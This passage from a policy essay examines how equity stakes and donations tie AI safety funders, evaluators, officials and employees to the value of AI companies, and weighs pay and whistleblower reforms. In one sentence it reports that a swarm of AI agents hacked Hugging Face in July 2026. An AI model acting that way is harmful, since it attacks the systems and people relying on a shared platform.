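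AI shares only work as a hedge if the investor can sell them in time, and Tallinn has acknowledged that he couldn't easily sell shares in private companies. Hedging also doesn't require funding a new AI company. Buying Alphabet shares from another investor would provide a similar hedge without giving Alphabet new money, whereas Tallinn helped Anthropic start by leading its first funding round.

Critics also think engineers and other investors see a safety funder's investment as a sign that the company is trustworthy, and that investing makes it awkward for the funder to criticise the company later. The computer scientist Wei Dai said he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn called this kind of criticism fair, but didn't think the world would clearly be better if he had refused to invest.

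Investors might also gain influence. Moskovitz was for a time a board observer at Anthropic, which let him attend meetings but not vote. In ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, several philanthropic investors said they hoped to help Anthropic keep its commitments. They recognised that their presence could make the company look better than it is, and each said they were prepared to sell if it failed to live up to its values.

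That threat has had little force since the listing. A small investor who sells on the Nasdaq takes no money from Anthropic, because another investor pays for the shares. Amazon owns about 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, according to Zinner, and even they have no general vote. Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after Moskovitz called for a slowdown, but no public evidence connects the two.

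A stake in one company gives a safety funder a reason to favour that company over its rivals. It gives less reason to favour speed in general, since a funder with Anthropic shares could profit from a rule that slowed OpenAI more than Anthropic. Nobody has traced a grant by either man to his Anthropic shares.

### What Coefficient Giving's rules cover

Most of Moskovitz and Tuna's grants go through Coefficient Giving, which they helped to found under the name Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to list the relationships and financial interests that might affect their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers then recommend what to do, such as telling the other people approving the grant about the conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or asking the investigator to recuse herself.

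Staff may not trade the shares of companies on a restricted list. This stops them from profiting from inside information, but the public summary of the policy includes no requirement to sell existing shares. A grant investigator who already owns shares in a restricted company might even have to keep them.

The rules apply to staff, but the most discussed conflicts concern people around the organisation. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported when he joined Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing. He discloses in his public writing that she owns significant Anthropic equity, but not how much.

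Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That was true for most of its history, because most of its money came from Facebook wealth. But Smith reports that Anthropic's executives favour it and that observers expect it to be a main channel for the new gifts.

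### Safety groups that may live on Anthropic shares

The technology site TNW concluded from Berger's interview that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, its staff's pledges and the company's matching gifts would be worth half as much to the groups that check its work.

Anthropic has recognized part of the problem in its February 2026 safety policy, which recommends independent reviews and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A nonprofit's budget can therefore depend on the value of Anthropic shares even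 if it owns none.

Transformer found that safety groups handle this very differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions, and says that in practice it is usually stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff. (Transformer itself discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

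Even METR's rule leaves a gap when money passes through a fund. An Anthropic engineer could give shares to a fund, which could sell them and make a grant to an evaluator. The evaluator would have accepted nothing from an Anthropic executive, but its managers may still know that next year's money will come from Anthropic shares.

Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll because the groups that fund it depend on Moskovitz's shares in the company. He values the shares at more than $7.7 billion and says the Good Ventures Foundation holds them. He may be right about the foundation, but Moskovitz's spokesman hasn't confirmed it. "Payroll" is the wrong word, since METR refuses Anthropic's money, and a funder's shareholding doesn't show that METR changed any result.

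Some actions by safety groups count against Bass's claim. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting in October 2026. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers broke openly with Anthropic in the months before the listing, when its staff were about to have billions to give away. If the prospect of gifts had bought off the whole field, it should have criticized Anthropic unusually little in those months.

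The money could still affect which groups grow, even if it changes nobody's mind. Suppose one group tests models, another campaigns for a ban on training them, and each has $5 million a year. If donors with Anthropic shares give the testers another $20 million and the campaigners nothing, the testers can hire five times as many people, so officials and journalists will hear from them more often.

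Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may simply think that protests do less good than research. One way to investigate would be to check whether Coefficient treated groups that wanted to halt AI development differently before 2021, when Moskovitz had no Anthropic shares, but few such groups existed then.

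The pressure on safety groups could also make them too harsh on a rival. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Smith reports that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Nobody has produced evidence that Redwood was too hard on OpenAI, which chose the group itself, though the funding could raise that suspicion.

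### The OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict than any of these groups, because it oversees OpenAI and owns about 26 per cent of it. At the $852 billion valuation of August 2026, that stake was worth about $220 billion. A delay that lowered the valuation by 1 per cent would cost the foundation $2.2 billion, more than 50 times what it gave away in 2025.

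The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares that becomes valuable only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Like a stock option, it rewards very large gains without adding to the foundation's loss if the company fails.

This holding gives the foundation a financial reason to favour both speed and one particular company. Defenders of the holding can argue that the foundation's directors don't own the stake personally, and that a charity meant to benefit humanity should be willing to lose money for that purpose. But the directors could also justify protecting the stake's value because $2.2 billion would pay for a lot of medical research, just as an employee who has pledged her shares to charity might justify protecting theirs. No public evidence shows that the stake has influenced a decision to release a model.

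By contrast, Anthropic describes the trustees of its trust as "financially disinterested." They reportedly receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares, so they don't directly lose money if the directors they elect delay a model.

A trustee can have other ties, though. Kanika Bahl, one of the first trustees, ran the charity Evidence Action, which has received at least $200 million from Moskovitz and Tuna, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). That money came overwhelmingly from Facebook, and nothing suggests it affected her work on the trust. But as Anthropic's shares reach more charities, it will become harder to find trustees who know about philanthropy or AI safety and whose employers receive no such shares. Jason Matheny, another early trustee, left the trust to avoid a potential conflict with his other work.

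### Former employees who now judge the companies

Many people who evaluate AI companies or campaign about them used to work at one, and some still own its shares. An evaluator who owns OpenAI shares has a reason to be lenient with OpenAI and strict with Anthropic. She could decline to judge either company, but if most of her colleagues also came from one of the two, there may be nobody left to evaluate them.

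She may not be able to sell her shares either, unless the company includes former staff in a tender offer. She could give them away if the company allowed it, but that is a lot to ask of someone whose savings are mostly in those shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, may still have the equity OpenAI let him keep. If so, a forecast of rapid progress from his group might make OpenAI look more valuable, but the regulation he favours would probably make it look less valuable. Jacob Coxon, who still owned OpenAI shares when he resigned from Anthropic, has kept campaigning against both companies' financial interests. On the day of Anthropic's listing, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted to ban AI that builds better AI.

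### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that sells tools for testing and protecting AI models.

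Opponents argued that the bill would create customers for Gray Swan. Hendrycks replied in July that he would give up his equity and keep advising the company without pay. He also challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to sell their own AI holdings. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan would have given him a financial reason to favour regulation, not speed or a particular AI developer. He kept supporting the bill after giving them up, which suggests that they weren't his reason for supporting it. This isn't proof, because anyone who has campaigned publicly for a bill would find it embarrassing to change sides. But divesting did remove the objection, so people could argue about the bill instead. His opponents' shares also gave them a conflict of interest, but in favour of speed.

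### The American statute and David Sacks

Officials in the executive branch of the US government can commit a crime by acting on a conflict of interest. Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, an official may not take a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" if she knows it would affect her finances or those of her spouse, minor child or certain business partners. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she broke the law wilfully. Prosecutors don't have to show that the money changed her decision.

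Particular matters include contracts with one company and rules aimed at a single industry, but not broad policies that affect many different kinds of people. An official with AI shares can therefore legally help to shape some AI policy without a waiver. The law also doesn't apply to the president, the vice-president or members of Congress.

An official can get a waiver from the person who appointed her if she discloses the interest first and he finds that it isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect her service. Under ethics rules, he should consider the size of the holding relative to her total wealth. A $2 million holding is two-thirds of a $3 million fortune but only 1 per cent of a $200 million one, so the very rich can keep their shares more easily. Members of federal advisory committees can also get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential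 conflict.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served part-time and stayed at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He and the firm sold large holdings, and the White House gave him separate waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI while keeping other investments.

In November 2025, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It reported that policies he promoted could help those companies and his friends in the industry. Sacks called the accusations false. His side said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

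The count of 449 makes Sacks's conflict of interest look worse than it is, because almost every software company now says it uses AI, and many of these stakes may be small. Even after he sold his largest holdings, though, his remaining investments gave him a reason to favour speed across the industry, because a broad portfolio of companies that use AI gains when models become cheaper and better and few rules apply to them. They gave him little reason to favour any one developer.

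He did push for faster AI development. He supported looser limits on AI chip exports, wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would benefit it. He might well have held these views even if he had owned no shares, since the president who appointed him wanted much the same policies and many Republicans with no AI investments agreed. Nobody has publicly traced any decision to a particular holding.

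Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council only makes recommendations, so he has less direct power over AI policy than before, but section 208 also covers its members.

### Ian Hogarth's shares

In June 2023, Britain chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, reportedly including Anthropic. Two months before his appointment, he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling on companies to slow down the race to build "God-like AI".

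British officials' conflicts of interest fall mainly under codes of conduct and terms agreed with their department, rather than a criminal statute like section 208. The government said Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built the most general AI models or safety tools for them. This was stricter than Sacks's arrangement on the holdings that mattered most, those in companies whose models the taskforce was going to test. Shares in Anthropic would have given Hogarth a reason to favour one of the developers he was negotiating with, though he had asked all of them to slow down when he still owned his investments. No decision by the taskforce has been publicly linked to his holdings.

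Selling early can be expensive. Someone who sold $100,000 of Anthropic shares in mid-2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion, probably gave up more than $10 million by the time of the listing. American law lets full-time officials postpone capital gains tax on shares they have to sell, but this doesn't compensate them for the growth they miss, and part-time officials like Sacks don't qualify. A government that insists on divestment may therefore lose candidates who expect AI to advance fastest, including some who are most worried about it.

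## Pay terms that would make slowing down or dissenting cheaper

A government can require an official to sell her AI shares before she starts work, but an AI company can hardly require the same of its engineers, because shares are a large part of their pay. It can change the terms on which they hold the shares, but the right change depends on how the shares influence them. Letting employees keep more money when they leave would help someone who keeps quiet because she would lose $6 million by leaving. It would do nothing for a colleague who could already leave without losing money but hopes the next launch will double her savings.

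### Cheaper exits

The simplest way to reduce what staff forfeit when they leave or are fired is to let shares vest sooner. OpenAI cut the wait before new hires' first shares vest from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI wanted new staff to "take risks without fear of being let go" before their first shares vested, as quoted in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). It was competing for recruits and probably wasn't thinking of dissent, but the change could also make it less risky for new staff to report a bad test result in their third month.

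A company could go further and replace four-year grants with a new one-year grant each year. The engineer whose $2 million grant quadrupled in value would forfeit $6 million by leaving after a year. If she had instead received $500,000 of shares for that year, they would all have vested by month twelve, leaving her with the same $2 million and nothing to forfeit. But her next $500,000 grant would contain only a quarter as many shares. If the price then stayed level, she would earn $3.5 million over four years instead of $8 million. Applicants who expect the price to rise would therefore prefer the four-year grant.

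A company could also keep the four-year grant but let it continue vesting for a year after someone resigns over safety. The engineer would then forfeit $4 million instead of $6 million. Her wealth would still depend on the share price during the year when she most wanted to criticise the company, so it would be better to pay her the value of that year's shares in cash when she left.

The cheapest remedy is a binding promise that employees' shares will never depend on their silence. OpenAI's exit papers imposed that condition until 2024. They put nearly $2 million of Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The promise should also cover tender offers. Employees who leave would still lose their unvested shares.

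Outsiders can also support people who leave. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, offers grants for legal defence and helps staff find lawyers, many of whom work for free. It also lets staff consult independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A worried employee might learn from an expert that she is mistaken before she gives anything up. But no grant fund could replace what staff forfeit. Compensating ten average Anthropic employees for their unvested RSUs would have cost $160 million at the offer price.

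Nobody has shown that any of these terms leads more staff to object. If OpenAI kept records of the concerns staff raised, it could check whether new hires raised more after it dropped the vesting cliff.

### Who decides that a resignation was about safety

If shares keep vesting only for people who resign over safety, someone has to decide which resignations qualify. The company is a poor choice, because each time it approved one it would lose money and concede that the complaint was serious. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

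An independent panel would be fairer. It should ask whether the employee reasonably believed there was a serious danger, not whether she was right, since experts disagree about the same evidence. But a lenient test would attract false claims. Suppose 100 people leave in a year, ten of them over safety. If, with $2 million at stake, a third of the other 90 also claimed to have left over safety, 30 of the 40 claims would be false. The panel could require a written objection from several months before the resignation. That would stop most opportunists, but it would also exclude people who had only complained in meetings.

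A company could avoid the problem by giving everyone who leaves six months of extra vesting, whatever their reason. If 370 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff left in a year and each kept an extra $3 million, this would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of the company's value at its listing. Anthropic could afford that, but the bigger drawback would be losing people it wanted to keep.

### Loosening the tie to the share price

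Replacing equity with cash would stop staff from wanting a high share price, which making it cheaper to leave doesn't do. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. Replacing that equity would cost the company roughly $245,000 to $317,000 in cash per engineer each year, which a company short of cash can't easily afford.

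A cheaper option for a listed company is to sell each employee's shares automatically as they vest and give her the money. The value of her unvested shares would still rise and fall with the share price, but she would no longer build up a large vested holding.

She could also spread her money across rival companies. Suppose she has $8 million in her employer's shares, and a delay shifts 1 per cent of the company's value to three rivals of the same size. She loses $80,000. If she had $2 million in each of the four companies, she would lose $20,000 on her employer and gain the same amount on the others. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would count as lower enmity.

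Some evidence from other industries suggests that shared ownership reduces competition. In a 2018 study, the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found higher US air fares on routes where the same investors owned large stakes in competing airlines, though other economists dispute the result. Competition authorities might therefore object to AI staff holding shares in rival companies. Staff who held shares across the industry would have less reason to beat a rival, but they would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down, so they would have as much reason as before to oppose a general pause.

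### OpenAI's capped returns

When OpenAI (2019) created its profit-making subsidiary, it announced that it would cap returns for investors and employees and that any excess would go to the nonprofit. It negotiated each cap separately and set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. The contracts opened with a prominent warning that the company's mission came first, even if investors and employees lost their whole stake. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with investors' interests.

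A cap on returns discourages the gambles that an option encourages. The chief executive in the earlier example could gamble on a $100 share going to either $140 or $40, with even odds. An ordinary shareholder would lose $10 on average. If her own return stopped at $100, she would get either $100 or $40, an average loss of $30, so she would have a stronger reason to refuse. The cap has this effect only when the price is near it. Someone whose units have risen fivefold, with a cap of 100 times her original stake, gains as much from the next rise as any shareholder.

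Sam Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI's profit cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post on an online forum. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double them about every four years. It does not establish how the limits applied to employees. OpenAI released ChatGPT and reached a $500 billion valuation with the caps in place, so they did not visibly slow it down.

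OpenAI dropped its caps on investors' returns in October 2025, when it switched to ordinary stock. The essay *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* calls this "an enormous loss", only slightly offset by the extra equity the nonprofit will receive if the company does very well. Such caps are hard to keep because a growing company needs more money from the investors whose returns they limit.

### Deferral, clawback and pay that works like debt

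After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in several countries made banks hold back part of staff bonuses for years (deferral). Some also required clawback, which let banks recover pay after misconduct or a serious failure came to light.

In a 2021 study, the accounting researchers Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that banks took less risk after Britain introduced its pay rules, but that more of their chief executives left voluntarily. Other reforms were under way at the same time, so the pay rules may not fully explain the drop in risk. In a theoretical paper, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp concluded that moderate deferral of pay can improve risk management but that very strict requirements backfire. In 2025, Britain cut the longest wait for senior bankers' bonuses from eight years to four, partly to help its banks compete.

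Clawbacks can replace one kind of bad behaviour with another. Lilian Chan and colleagues reported in 2015 that American companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts manipulated their accounting less, but made more use of business decisions, such as cutting research, to make profits look better. Similarly, if an AI company took back shares over falsified safety tests, its staff might run fewer tests.

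As a Nasdaq-listed company, Anthropic must already claw back executive pay that depended on misstated financial results. The rule doesn't cover ordinary staff or shares that vest with time alone, and it wouldn't apply if Anthropic released a dangerous model but reported its accounts correctly.

Deferring pay also makes people lose more by leaving if they forfeit the deferred part. A company can avoid this by letting shares vest on the normal schedule but forbidding their sale for several years, so that people who leave keep their vested shares. Clawback clauses should apply only to things an outsider can check, such as a falsified test result, because letting managers take back shares for vaguely defined "misconduct" would revive the threat in OpenAI's old exit papers.

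Debt-like pay is a fixed sum that the company owes an employee years later and that she may lose if it goes bankrupt. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of doubling a company's value or bankrupting it. An employee with $5 million in shares ends up with $10 million or nothing, so she breaks even on average. If the company owes her $5 million instead, she gets $5 million or nothing, so she should refuse the gamble. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks whose chief executives had more debt-like pay relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and did better in the financial crisis, though this may be because cautious executives chose that kind of pay.

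Debt-like pay could even give staff at an AI company a reason to favour speed. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If so, it could go bankrupt by growing too slowly, and staff who were owed fixed sums would want it to grow faster.

### Rewards for reporting

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties, but only when these exceed $1 million. OpenAI's staff can already use the scheme, because private companies can also commit securities fraud. The scheme is more useful at a listed company. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts and descriptions of its risks, which staff can compare with what they see at work. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI staff may be able to use the law behind the scheme when a listed company breaks securities law in deploying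 or marketing its technology. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff at listed companies who report shareholder fraud, though its protections seem to have made little difference elsewhere.

The SEC's whistleblower scheme rewards reports of securities violations, so a report that a model is dangerous doesn't qualify on its own. Anthropic's prospectus already warns of existential risk, so an employee who told the SEC that Anthropic's models could kill everyone would not be contradicting anything the company had told investors. She would have a better case if the company had told investors an accident might happen when one already had.

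No American scheme pays people for reporting a model just because it is dangerous. Congress has considered rewards for tips about illegal exports of AI chips, which foreign citizens could also claim, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. A reward for reporting danger would be harder to fund, because if the company has broken no law, there is no penalty to share with the person who reported it.

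### Legal protection in California, Europe and Congress

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading companies. The section covers workers who report lawbreaking to the government or within their company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, fills part of that gap. It protects safety reports only if the risk could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, so a pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon might not qualify.

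The European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press about an imminent danger. But they offer no rewards and probably don't help a researcher who works in San Francisco.

The proposed federal law, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would cover her. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action a year later. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), a separate draft, also has a whistleblower section.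 In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act.

Grassley's bill would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers it to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of report. But Gitau and colleagues warn that the danger must also involve a "failure to appropriately respond", which would let a company defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also note that the bill protects reports to managers, regulators and Congress but does not mention the press. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example of a concern that such a law would have protected employees for raising. But employees took that concern to journalists, and the bill might not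 have protected them for that.

An employee who proves retaliation under the bill would get her job back, compensation and double her lost pay. The bill also leaves unclear whether lost pay includes equity, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. If the engineer earns a $300,000 salary and would have vested $2 million of shares in the year it takes to win her case, double pay would be $600,000 without the shares and $4.6 million with them. She would have to decide whether to speak without knowing which figure applies.

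Gitau and colleagues want the law to cover equity explicitly and to presume retaliation if the company acts against someone within 90 days of her report. They also propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum would be more than $600 million at its recent rate of sales. They would also protect foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer, since some could lose the right to stay in the country as well as their shares.

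Some employees stay silent because they don't know that an agreement is unenforceable. An SEC rule therefore bans agreements that impede reports to the agency, even if nobody has tried to enforce them. One company paid an $18 million penalty under that rule in fiscal 2024. Sayidali and colleagues want the same ban in AI law, plus a sentence that defines taking back an employee's equity as retaliation.

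### Losing researchers to a less careful company

The main case against changing pay is that a careful company could lose its researchers to a careless one. Suppose it replaces shares that a researcher expects to be worth $10 million with $3 million in cash, while a rival offers her shares with the same expected value as the old ones. In Besley and Ghatak's model, she stays only if she values the mission at $7 million or more. If she leaves, she takes her skills to a company that may test its models less. The departures of British bank chiefs suggest that companies do lose people this way. A careful company might be better off without people who would leave for money, but not if it can't stay at the frontier without them.

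This objection applies most strongly to caps, deferral and debt-like pay, and much less to better exit terms, which applicants value. OpenAI, for example, dropped its vesting cliff while competing for staff. But if leaving is easier, the most worried employees may go first and leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less.

| Remedy | Can one company adopt it alone? | Likely effect on recruiting |
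|---|---|---|
| Never making shares depend on silence | Yes | Helps slightly |
| No cliff, or extra vesting for leavers | Yes | Helps, but staff also leave more easily |
| One-year grants | Yes | Hurts if applicants expect the price to rise |
| Cash instead of shares | Yes, if it has the cash | Hurts if applicants expect the price to rise |
| Automatic sale of vested shares | Yes, once it is listed | Small if staff can opt out |
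| Shares in several rivals | Yes for listed rivals; private ones would have to agree | Small |
| Cap on returns | Yes, though investors may resist | Hurts |
| Deferral, clawback or debt-like pay | Yes | Hurts unless rivals do the same |
| Whistleblower awards and legal protection | No, these need legislation | Little, since they cover every company |

A law could impose the costlier terms on every American AI company, as British regulators did with banks. That would remove most of the recruiting disadvantage at home, but researchers could still move to a company abroad.
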